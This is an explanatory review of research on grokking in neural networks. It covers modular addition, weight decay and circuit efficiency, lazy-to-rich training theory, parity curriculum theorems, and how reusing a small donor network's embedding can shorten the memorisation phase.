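# Pre-training and curriculum learning as ways to shorten the memorisation phase before neural networks generalise

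## What the memorisation phase is and how its length is measured

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, performs near chance on held-out examples (those kept back for testing) for a long time afterwards, and then becomes almost perfectly accurate on them. The memorisation phase is the period when accuracy is high on the training examples but still near chance on the held-out ones. It can take up nearly all of a training run. Researchers at OpenAI reported grokking in 2022, and the delay was surprising because most networks improve on both sets of examples more or less together. Two possible ways to shorten the phase are pre-training, which starts the network from earlier training, and a curriculum, which controls which examples it is trained on first.

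### Addition with a modulus of 113

The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, the modulus. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, few enough to write out in full. If a network trains on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and not on the other 8,939, the train fraction is 30%.

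A lookup table of the 3,830 training pairs would score 100% on them but would have to guess on the 8,939 held-out pairs. With 113 possible answers, it would get about 79 of those right. A network that had learned the rule would score near 100% on both sets, so training accuracy does not distinguish it from the table. The input format doesn't help the network learn the rule either, because each number is encoded as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 61 comes after 60.

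Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect on tables of this kind (*Grokking*, 2022). In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of all pairs for division modulo 97. It fitted these pairs in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the network's weights. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They made this case deliberately extreme by switching off weight decay, a common aid to generalisation, to show how late generalisation can begin.

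They also varied the amount of data. On a harder table, the composition of permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50% when about 25 to 30% of the table was used for training. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together and the delay disappeared.

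### Two solutions inside one network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible input pairs. The network had generalised after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They found that it represented the numbers as rotations around a circle and added them by combining those rotations.

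The embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents an input symbol, places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency. What the embedding holds is the sine and cosine of that angle, and sines and cosines at a few such frequencies are known as Fourier features. Later layers combine them with a school identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

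This adds the two angles. A full turn of the circle brings the angle back to where it started, just as modular addition discards a full 113. The output layer then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, since some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. Summing over several frequencies widens the gap, because their peaks coincide only at the right answer. This network used five (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five from the network's output sharply reduced performance, and that removing everything else cut the loss, a measure of error, by 70%.

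Different networks can learn different versions of the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that simple one-layer networks without attention use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, that one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. These differences matter for any attempt to move learned parts from one network to another, because the two networks' versions may not match.

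Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the rule developed during training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted its examples without using those frequencies. It then spent much of the memorisation phase, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, slowly building the Fourier mechanism and relying on it more and more to answer the training pairs. Both accuracy curves looked flat during this time. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution faded and held-out performance jumped.

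The terminology varies. Nanda and colleagues use "memorization" only for the first 1,400 epochs. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) also use it for the fitting period, and they call the flat stretch after it the "plateau". The plateau is the part that pre-training or a curriculum would have to shorten.

### Why weight decay favours the rule, given enough data

Weight decay penalises large weights. With it, training reduces the sum

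error on the training examples + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The square root of the sum of squares is the weight norm. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower this total. The error term keeps falling as the correct answers get higher scores, which takes larger weights, and the penalty pushes the other way.

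Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that whether a network memorises its training examples or learns the general rule depends on which is more efficient, meaning which produces high scores from a smaller weight norm. Memorising becomes less efficient with every added example, because each needs its own storage, while the rule is as efficient for 12,000 examples as for 2,000. The critical data size is the number of examples at which the two are equally efficient. Below it, the network memorises and never generalises. Grokking occurs when the rule is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn.

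Varma and colleagues tested directly whether memorising more examples requires larger weights. Networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed a larger weight norm to produce the same scores as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. They then took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on smaller subsets of the data. Held-out accuracy collapsed below a critical size, which was the same regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. For addition modulo 113, they also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, a range they placed somewhat above the critical size. At least six ended at middling accuracy, as expected when neither solution is clearly favoured. The critical size on this task is therefore below roughly 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the total, well below the 30% usually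 used for training.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, interpret the threshold differently, as the smallest amount of data that determines a well-organised embedding. They trained a network to add numbers from 0 to 9 by summing the two numbers' embeddings and decoding the result. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both training examples, training moves the embeddings towards positions where the two embedding sums are equal, because the answers are the same. With enough of these constraints, all ten embeddings line up in order, and the network can answer pairs it has never seen. The theory predicted a threshold at a train fraction of about 0.4, which matched the results from trained networks. Varma and colleagues object that this account cannot explain networks that settle at intermediate accuracy. In both accounts, though, generalisation depends on a structure that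 takes time to form.

Varma and colleagues concede that the weight-decay explanation is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, as it did in the original run on division. They suspect that gradient descent, the basic training procedure, also favours efficient solutions, but less strongly than weight decay does. Bertolotti and Cazzola list eight works in which weight decay was not necessary for generalisation and three in which it was, and conclude that no single mechanism explains grokking. Other researchers describe grokking as a late switch from a network's initial features to learned ones.

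### Four things to measure

The time to generalisation is the number of steps from the start of training until held-out accuracy reaches a set level. The delay is this number minus the number of steps until training accuracy reaches a set level. Both can be calculated from the accuracy curves.

Researchers choose which accuracy levels to use. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) uses 99% for training accuracy and 95% for held-out accuracy, while *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% and 90%. A difference of a few percentage points hardly matters when the delay lasts thousands of steps and accuracy then rises sharply, but with a delay of only a few epochs, it can determine whether any delay is measured.

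Data needed is the smallest training fraction at which a network generalises within a given training budget. It is usually above the critical data size, because close to that threshold generalisation takes longer than any practical budget allows. Total training includes the training of any earlier network or stage. Steps are a poor unit for it when networks differ in size. Kataria found that doubling the width of networks with two hidden layers cut the steps to generalisation by a factor of about 1.2. By Kataria's own calculation, each step of the wider network takes four times the computation, so reaching generalisation takes more than three times as much computation overall.

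A hypothetical example shows how these measures can give different results. An untreated network fits its training pairs at step 1,000 and generalises at step 10,000. One treatment gives the network an embedding from an already trained donor network. The other adds heavy noise during training, which makes individual examples harder to memorise but doesn't help the network learn the rule.

| Invented figures, in steps | Untreated | Donor's embedding | Heavy noise |
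|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs fitted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Time to generalisation | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Delay | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Training of the donor | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |

Both treatments cut the delay by two thirds, but only the donor's embedding makes generalisation come sooner. The noise makes the memorisation phase start later. If every step takes the same compute, the donor's embedding is the option that uses the most once the donor's own training is counted. It would save compute overall if a second recipient (a network that starts from a donor's parts) could use the same embedding, because two recipients and one donor take 16,000 steps, against 20,000 for two untreated networks. The table doesn't show how much data is needed, and measuring that would take further runs at smaller train fractions.

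### Timing memorisation and generalisation separately

Real networks show the same divergence. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tried to predict the network size at which grokking begins. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on modular division, using ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, half of all pairs as training data and ten random seeds per setting. A network can raise its training accuracy on the real task by memorising or by learning the rule, so they timed memorisation on a separate dataset of the same size with random labels, which has no rule to learn. The memorisation time is the first epoch at which a network reaches 99% accuracy on that dataset. The generalisation time is the first epoch at which a network of the same size reaches 99% accuracy on held-out division pairs.

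The time to memorise and the time to generalise both fell as networks grew, but memorisation time fell faster. Generalisation was quicker in small networks, and there was no delay until networks were large enough for memorisation to become quicker and grokking to appear. Across the ten moduli, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than this. Some networks with ample room to memorise the whole training set still generalised without delay, so storage capacity did not explain the pattern.

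The small networks in this study look best when judged by the delay alone, but worst when judged by time to generalisation. According to the fitted curve, doubling the number of parameters cuts the epochs to generalisation by slightly more than half, so the large networks that grok still learn the rule sooner than the small ones that do not. A treatment that made a large network behave like a small one would eliminate grokking but slow learning.

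The study counted a network size as grokking if all ten seeds showed any positive delay. In the settings that Song and Ye re-ran as a check, the shortest delay across seeds was at most 16 epochs, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw delays of thousands of epochs with less data. (An epoch here is about 13 steps for a modulus of 113, but one step in Nanda and colleagues' set-up.) Song and Ye also scored training accuracy with dropout on and held-out accuracy with it off. Dropout randomly disables parts of the network. When they switched it off for the random-label runs and scored after each epoch, measured memorisation was two to fourteen times faster. Scoring the two accuracies differently may therefore partly explain some of the zero delays. The link between the crossing point and the onset of grokking also rests on only ten moduli, and the two quantities were calculated partly from the same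 accuracy curves.

Ordinary training settings can change the delay more than most treatments could. Across Kataria's 384 configurations, the delay ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Doubling the train fraction cut the time to generalisation about fourfold, and raising weight decay from 0.1 to 3 cut the delay by more than a factor of ten. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports, from 293 runs, that the delay is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay over a middle range. It also relates the delay to how far the weight norm must fall between memorisation and generalisation.

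Truong and colleagues, from the same research group, held the weight norm at a chosen level throughout training and found that the time to generalisation grew exponentially with that level, by about nineteen times across the range they tried. Rescaling the weights once, after memorisation, changed the time by no more than about 15%. A pre-trained network may start with a different weight norm as well as different features. The one-off rescaling result suggests that the norm alone would not explain a large speed-up under weight decay, at least in small networks without normalisation layers, where the norm has the most influence. A fair test of pre-training would still hold weight decay, train fraction and learning rate fixed.

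### Pre-training, fine-tuning and curricula

Pre-training is training on other data or another task before training on the task of interest. In modular addition, it might mean learning addition with a different modulus first, or reusing the embedding of a smaller network that has already generalised. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained network on a narrower task, such as training a language model on arithmetic problems after it has learned from general text. Researchers have looked for delayed generalisation at both stages in language models. A curriculum is a schedule that changes which examples a network sees during training, usually from easy to hard. Unlike pre-training, a curriculum can work within a single run on a single task.

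One hypothesis is that a new network can memorise at once but has to build the features for the rule from nothing, so memorisation brings the training error close to zero before those features are ready. If earlier training or well-chosen first examples supply useful features early enough, the network can use the rule as well as memorisation to reduce the training error from the start. Under this hypothesis, the delay between fitting and generalising should shrink because the network generalises sooner, not because it fits the training data more slowly.

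Some evidence suggests that the delay before generalisation depends on how fast parts of a network learn relative to each other. Varma and colleagues built a simulation with one memorising and one generalising component. It produced grokking when the generalising component learned slowly, but when both learned at the same speed, held-out error fell along with training error. The components were fixed tables with adjustable strengths, so the simulation shows that a difference in speed can be enough to cause grokking, but not that it does so in real networks. Liu and colleagues got a similar result by training a small addition model with separate learning rates for the embedding and the decoder that reads it. The delay vanished when the embedding learned somewhat faster than the decoder.

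Good features may not be enough for a network to generalise, however. Bertolotti and Cazzola point to an experiment by Pearce and colleagues in which networks had a well-organised embedding and still failed to generalise. Inherited features could also make the training examples easier to memorise. Both memorisation and generalisation would then happen sooner, and the delay between them could grow or shrink. A curriculum that starts with too few examples could strengthen the memorising solution it was meant to prevent, because weight decay favours memorising below the critical data size.

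## What has been proved about inherited features and easier first examples

The theorems on pre-training and curricula concern tasks simpler than modular addition. The theorem on inherited features is the most directly relevant to the memorisation phase. It gives conditions under which a large network that starts from a small network's embedding fits its training examples and generalises in the same step.

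### A small network as donor

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, call this method GrokTransfer. They first train a small donor network until its held-out accuracy is clearly above chance, though it can still be far from perfect. They then train a large recipient network whose embedding is the product of two matrices. One starts as a copy of the donor's embedding, and the other starts at random and converts the first to the recipient's size. The two networks can have different architectures, and they train on the same examples, so the method needs no extra data. Xu and colleagues tested it on tasks including modular arithmetic, but their theorem covers a simpler task, XOR.

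Each XOR input is a list of 80,000 numbers. The first two are each +1 or −1, and their product is the label. The other 79,998 are noise, each set to 0.05 or −0.05 at random, independently of the label. Together, the noise values form a vector about ten times as long as the informative pair (14 against 1.4), so a network can use them to memorise the 400 training examples. When Xu and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden neurons in the normal way, it fitted all 400 by epoch 5 and began to generalise around epoch 80. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) had already proved that such a delay occurs on closely related data, where held-out performance starts no better than guessing and later becomes nearly optimal.

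The donor has only three hidden neurons, and Xu and colleagues prove that no such network can be right more than 75% of the time. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the input's coordinates if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A neuron with a positive output on an input *x* therefore outputs zero on −*x*. But *x* and −*x* have the same label, because reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. If that label is +1, the network needs two different neurons with positive output weights to get both right. Reversing the sign of only the second coordinate of *x* and −*x* gives two inputs with the label −1, which need two neurons with negative output weights. Labelling all four inputs correctly therefore takes four neurons, so a network with three gets at least one input wrong in every such group.

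The trained donor reached about 75%. Each of its neurons had learned to detect one of the four combinations of the first two coordinates, and put very little weight on the noise. With these neurons as its embedding, the recipient receives three numbers for each example instead of 80,000:

| First two coordinates | Label | Numbers the recipient receives, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +1 | 0, 0, −2 |
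| −1, −1 | +1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 2, −2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | −2, 2, 0 |

The donor had no neuron for the combination (1, 1), but that combination still has its own row. The recipient receives the weighted sums before the donor's neurons turn negative values into zeros, so a sum of −2 is as informative as a sum of 2. A donor stuck at 75% can therefore pass on everything the task requires.

The noise that remains in these three numbers is small. The proof bounds it at about 0.2 for this set-up, up to a constant factor, while every row of the table lies at least 2 from zero. The recipient therefore gets almost identical inputs for the hundred or so training examples in each row, which leaves it little to memorise them by. The theorem states that, with high probability, the recipient classifies every training example correctly after one step of gradient descent. After the same step, its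 error rate on new examples is at most exp(−Ω(log² *n*)), where *n* is the number of training examples, and this bound shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*. The delay is zero because the recipient fits the training set and generalises in the same step.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Some of the conditions are mild. The noise must not be too large for the number of examples, the recipient's starting weights must be small, its one step must be a suitable size, and it must have at least 2 log³ *n* neurons, which is about 430 for 400 examples. The proof also assumes that the embedding and output weights stay fixed and only the layer between them is trained. Xu and colleagues say that training all layers would not change the result.

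The most important condition is the donor's quality. The proof assumes that the donor has found three of the four combinations and that its weights on the noise coordinates are small. Xu and colleagues could not derive this because the donor's training is too complicated to solve, so they trained donors with different amounts of noise and data and measured the results. The ratio of noise weights to useful weights was proportional to the size of the noise and to 1/√*n*, and the theorem assumes this pattern. It therefore shows what a good donor makes possible, but not whether training will produce one or how long that will take.

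The donor's held-out accuracy also jumped after a delay, near epoch 100, which was later than the large network's jump under normal training. Any saving in total compute comes from the donor's size, because an epoch with three neurons takes far less compute than one with 2,048.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) helps explain why the donor must have small noise weights as well as the right features. In the simple model it analyses, a network can have nearly learned the useful feature and still generalise late, because what it learned from irrelevant inputs still distorts its answers.

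A donor can also be too weak to help. Xu and colleagues tried one with a single neuron, which gives the recipient one number per example. Their networks have no bias terms, so the recipient's answer can depend only on the sign of this number. Each label has examples with both signs, so the recipient cannot learn the task however long it trains.

### Grokking as a late switch from fixed to learned features

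A more general theory of grokking also predicts that suitable starting features remove the delay. If training moves a network's weights *w* only slightly from their starting values *w*₀, its output is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

where the gradient ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) shows how the output for input *x* responds to a small change in each weight. These responses depend only on the starting weights, so they act as a fixed list of features, and training merely decides how much each one counts. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it first fits its training examples with its starting features and learns better ones only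 later.

The main example from Kumar and colleagues has *D* inputs, and the target is proportional to the square of one weighted sum of them. A network that keeps its starting features needs on the order of *D*² examples to generalise, while one that learns features needs on the order of *D*. With 100 inputs, this is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. Between those amounts, a network with fixed features can fit the training set but does not generalise, while one that learns features does both. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network in this range without weight decay, and it grokked. Its weight norm rose during training, so shrinking weights cannot explain this case.

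One of the two things that controlled the delay was the scale of the network's output. If a large factor multiplies the output, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the features hardly change. Reducing the factor shortened the delay until it vanished, including in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied on modular addition.

The other factor was how well the starting features suited the task. Kumar and colleagues varied this by changing the labels while keeping the inputs and the network the same. They ranked possible sets of labels by how easily the starting features could express them. With the first set in the ranking, training and held-out loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. This supports the idea behind pre-training, because a network whose features already suit the task can generalise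 while it is still in the lazy regime. However, a shorter delay may come with a worse final network. In the squared-sum task, networks with poorly suited starting features ended with lower held-out loss than networks with better ones, because they had to learn good features.

Kumar and colleagues do not calculate when the switch happens. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, do so for networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. If α is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the strength of weight decay, the switch comes at about

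(1/λ) log α

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λ*t*) but barely changes their direction. As long as the weights are large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the starting features suffice. Once α e^(−λ*t*) has fallen to about 1, they no longer do, and the network moves towards a solution with a small weight norm. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait, which agrees with the inverse relationship that *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports.

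Lyu and colleagues illustrate the two phases by training a model on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. Their theory predicts that during the lazy phase such a model reproduces the training entries and fills in the others with zeros. The model fitted the training entries after about ten steps and began to get the others right only after about a million.

Lyu and colleagues also constructed a task on which the early solution was the right one. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and held-out examples, but with more training its held-out accuracy fell to nearly 50%. They call this "misgrokking". A network given a good start by pre-training may therefore still get worse with further training, because weight decay may pull it towards a solution that suits the task less well.

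*To Grok Grokking* (2026) points out a gap in the proof by Lyu and colleagues. The proof shows only that the network reaches a point meeting a necessary condition for the smallest norm. Other points can meet that condition too, so the proof does not strictly guarantee generalisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a separate formal analysis with the same two phases, a quick fit using the starting features and a slow drift towards learned ones.

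If the switch to the rich regime explains the delay, a better initialisation could remedy it without pre-training. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as the result of a poor initialisation and recommends settings that put the network in the rich regime from the outset, such as smaller starting weights. These settings require no extra compute, so a donor network is worth training only if it does better than a well-chosen random start.

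### Evidence that the switch is not the whole cause

Xu and colleagues made this comparison on addition modulo 113, training on 25% of the pairs. They tried starting weights from 0.1 to 1.5 times the default size, together with a range of learning rates and weight decays. The delay remained even with the best settings.

They then represented the numbers in four different ways and tuned the settings for each. The network grokked with one-hot codes, which treat every number as an arbitrary symbol, and with a general-purpose text embedding from OpenAI. It generalised gradually with binary codes, and with Fourier features it fitted the training pairs and generalised at the same time. Xu and colleagues also tracked how fast the network's features, meaning the gradients described above, changed between epochs. The pattern was similar in all four cases, although the delays were very different, so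 the timing of the switch cannot be the only thing that determines the delay.

This is stronger evidence against output scale or weight size as the sole cause than against the whole theory. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the match between starting features and task also matters, and Fourier features clearly suit modular addition better than one-hot codes do. The search over settings is also limited, because it selected those that reached 90% held-out accuracy soonest, which may not be the ones with the shortest delay. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) found that the effect of output scale can be confounded with the effects of other training settings, which weakens the theory's support from experiments where changing the scale made the delay disappear.

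### Why biased examples reveal a parity

Most theorems about curricula concern parity. An input has *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The network is not given their positions. With *d* = 100 and *k* = 3, for instance, the label might be the product of coordinates 7, 23 and 61.

Parity is hard to learn when +1 and −1 are equally common. Neither coordinate 7 alone nor coordinates 7 and 23 together help predict the label. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, and a set with two correct coordinates is no more correlated with the label than a set with none. Gradient descent improves a guess in small steps, so it gets almost no signal about which coordinates are correct.

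Biased inputs change this. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each has mean *m*. For example, a coordinate with *m* = 0.9 is +1 with probability 95%. The label *y* is the product of *k* coordinates, so its mean is *m*^*k*. The covariance of *y* with a coordinate *x*ⱼ is the mean of *yx*ⱼ minus the product of the means of *y* and *x*ⱼ.

- If *x*ⱼ is relevant, it appears twice in *yx*ⱼ and cancels, because its square is always 1. The other *k* − 1 coordinates remain, and their product has mean *m*^(*k*−1). The covariance is *m*^(*k*−1) − *m*^(*k*+1), which equals *m*^(*k*−1)(1 − *m*²).
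- If *x*ⱼ is irrelevant, *yx*ⱼ is a product of *k* + 1 independent coordinates, with mean *m*^(*k*+1). The covariance is *m*^(*k*+1) − *m*^(*k*+1) = 0.

| Covariance with a relevant coordinate | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 | *m* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.154 | 0.088 |
| *k* = 20 | 0 | 0.0000014 | 0.026 | 0.037 |

For *k* = 3 and *m* = 0.9, a few hundred examples are enough to distinguish the three relevant coordinates from the other 97. Larger parities need a stronger bias.

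A network trained only on biased examples can learn them perfectly and still fail on balanced ones, which it almost never sees. At *m* = 0.9, an input with 100 coordinates contains about five −1s, and inputs with fifty almost never occur. The natural curriculum therefore starts with biased examples, to find the relevant coordinates, and then moves to balanced examples, to learn how those coordinates combine.

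### The curriculum theorems

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) prove in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that this works for any even *k*. In their proof, the first layer of a two-layer network takes one step on a large batch of biased examples, which is enough to identify the relevant coordinates. The second layer then trains on balanced examples. With a loss function chosen to suit the proof, the total computation grows as *d*³*k*⁸, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the target error. With the more common hinge loss and *k* at most *d*/2, their bound is *d*¹⁹. Without a curriculum, gradient methods of limited precision need *d*^Ω(*k*) computations, so the exponent grows with *k*.

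The bounds therefore show an advantage for large parities. For *k* = 20 and *d* = 100, the better bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶, while there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of coordinates. For *k* = 3, however, the bound is in the billions, far more than the 161,700 possible sets. In an experiment with *k* = 20 and *d* = 100, a network that began with examples at *m* = 0.95 learned the parity in 16,000 epochs, while one trained only on balanced examples was still at chance after 25,000. The calculation above helps to explain the choice of bias, because 0.95 is almost exactly the value that maximises the covariance for *k* = 20.

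Cornacchia and Mossel assume that the learner can request labelled examples with any bias, but in practice the dataset is usually fixed. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) remove this assumption in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. Both of their training methods use the same dataset, in which a small fraction of the examples are biased and the rest are balanced. Standard training mixes all the examples together, while the curriculum starts with the biased ones, which it identifies by counting the −1s in each input, without knowing the hidden coordinates.

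When *m* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, diluting the biased examples to 1% of the training data reduces the gap in covariance between relevant and irrelevant coordinates from 0.154 to about 0.0015. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained with the curriculum learns the parity in about *d* steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If *k* is at least 6 and the biased fraction is below about 1/*d*³, any fully connected network of similar size given standard training still performs close to chance after the same number of steps.

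The curriculum reduces the number of steps but not the amount of data needed. The rarer the biased examples are, the larger the collection must be to contain enough of them. The comparison also assumes very large batches. With *d* = 100 and one biased example per hundred million, it requires around 10¹⁶ examples per step and 10²⁶ in the whole collection, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound applies to gradient descent with added noise, because nobody has a method for proving such bounds without the noise. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments at realistic sizes, the curriculum still reduced the number of steps when biased examples were rare, but it did harm when they made up half the data.

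Cornacchia and Mossel also describe targets for which a curriculum of this kind does not help. In a "Hamming mixture", the label is the parity of one set of coordinates, *S*, if the number of +1s is below a threshold, and the parity of a disjoint set, *T*, if it is above. If the mostly −1 inputs of the first stage fall below the threshold and balanced inputs lie above it, the network learns *S* in the first stage and has to start again with *T* in the second. They prove that any curriculum with a bounded number of stages that ends on balanced inputs fails for some threshold. If the size of *T* grows with *d*, noisy gradient descent on a network of polynomial size then does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. The threshold depends on the curriculum, so this does not rule out a schedule designed for a particular mixture. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually,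 so that the inputs pass through every count of +1s, would succeed.

Other theorems use different kinds of easy example. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the first phase sets every coordinate except the first to +1, and each later phase lets one more vary. A transformer then only has to multiply the parity it has already learned by one new coordinate. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) keeps the inputs the same and varies the errors in the labels. It considers two classes, one of them rare, separated by a flat boundary. Training first on data whose wrong labels are concentrated near the boundary removes much of the extra difficulty of learning later from data with wrong labels everywhere.

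It is doubtful how far these results extend to ordinary training. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) observes that proofs for parity and similar tasks depend on tailored data, specialised architectures or unusual training procedures, such as training one layer at a time. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) notes that curricula often improve supervised learning little, where each example comes with its correct answer. Parity on balanced inputs is an extreme case because no single coordinate carries information about the label, and tasks that give the network partial clues from the start have less to gain.

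### Fresh examples and fixed training sets

The curriculum theorems have little bearing on the memorisation phase because they mostly count steps on fresh examples. Abbe and colleagues assume the network trains on each example at most once, and Cornacchia and Mossel draw new examples at every step. Memorising an example does not help if it will not appear again. The network's accuracy on each batch before training on it also estimates its accuracy on new examples from the same distribution, so the two cannot differ much.

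Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment produced curves that look like grokking. Throughout the first stage, the error on biased examples fell while the error on balanced ones stayed at one half. The error on balanced examples dropped sharply soon after training on them began. But in the first stage the network had learned a rule that worked on new biased examples, though not on balanced ones, rather than memorising its training data. The length of the plateau also depended on when the experimenters changed the data. When they changed the bias gradually, there was no plateau, and the error on balanced examples declined slowly.

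Lyu and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that sparse parity can produce grokking when the training set is fixed. Abbe and colleagues ran experiments on fixed sets of 10,000 to a million examples, and for some mixtures the curriculum reduced the number needed for near-perfect accuracy. They did not prove a theorem comparing the data needed with and without the curriculum, and they did not measure the delay between memorisation and generalisation. With a fixed set, there is again a risk that the curriculum starts with too few examples. If 1% of 100,000 examples are biased, the first stage can only repeat about 1,000 of them.

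## Experiments that start a network from one already trained

The experiments with donor networks use fixed training sets, so the networks can memorise their examples and show a delay before generalising. In the simplest experiments, the donor and recipient learn the same task from the same examples. Results vary much more when the donor was trained on a different task.

### Reusing an embedding on the same task

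Xu and colleagues first compared four embeddings that need no donor network, using addition modulo 113. Only Fourier features removed the delay altogether. They wrote these features by hand, using the frequencies 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. None of these is among the five that Nanda and colleagues found in their trained network. The exact choice should matter little, because 113 is prime, so every frequency from 1 to 112 gives each number its own position on the circle.

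Stronger weight decay does not explain the result. The best settings for Fourier features had a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 5 for one-hot codes. Their learning rate was ten times higher, but the product of learning rate and weight decay, which determines how much the weights shrink at each step, was still five times lower.

One of the other three embeddings, OpenAI's text embedding, was itself pre-trained on general text, but it did not remove the delay. Binary codes made learning smoother for addition but not for multiplication modulo 113. An embedding seems to shorten the memorisation phase only if it contains the information the task needs.

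For most tasks, nobody can write such features down in advance. GrokTransfer gets them from a small donor network, and Xu and colleagues tested it on modular addition, modular multiplication and a parity of three coordinates out of 40. On the modular tasks, the donor represented each number by a list of four values and had 16 hidden neurons, while the recipient used lists of 128 values and layers of 512 neurons. Recipients that started from a donor improved steadily on held-out examples, whereas the same networks trained from scratch barely improved for a long time and then improved suddenly. On the parity task, the donor had only 70% held-out accuracy when its first layer was transferred to the recipient, which then became more accurate than the donor.

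The saving is clearest for an eight-layer transformer learning addition. Xu and colleagues copied the donor's embedding into the transformer when the donor first reached 30% held-out accuracy. Training took 2.8 seconds for the donor and 71.1 seconds for the transformer, compared with 392.7 seconds for the transformer from scratch. This cut the total training time to about a fifth, and the donor accounted for less than 4% of that time. The donor needed roughly 2,000 epochs and the transformer 1,000, but running the donor on one example takes about 1,400 arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10 million for the transformer. These times exclude the search for good training settings, which covered up to 1,152 combinations.

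On a two-layer transformer, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% held-out accuracy was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast, an earlier method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. These figures cover only the delay and exclude the epochs spent training the donor network.

### Moving the delay to a cheaper network

The donor still has its own memorisation phase. To test whether a recipient could start before that phase ended, Xu and colleagues copied the donor's embedding at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 and trained a recipient from each copy for 10,000 epochs. Recipients reached higher final accuracy when the donor's held-out accuracy was higher at the time of copying. They reached near-perfect accuracy with little delay only if the donor had already begun to generalise, though 30% donor accuracy was enough for the eight-layer transformer.

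GrokTransfer therefore moves the wait for useful features into a small network, where each epoch takes thousands of times less compute. This saves compute as long as a network that small can learn the features.

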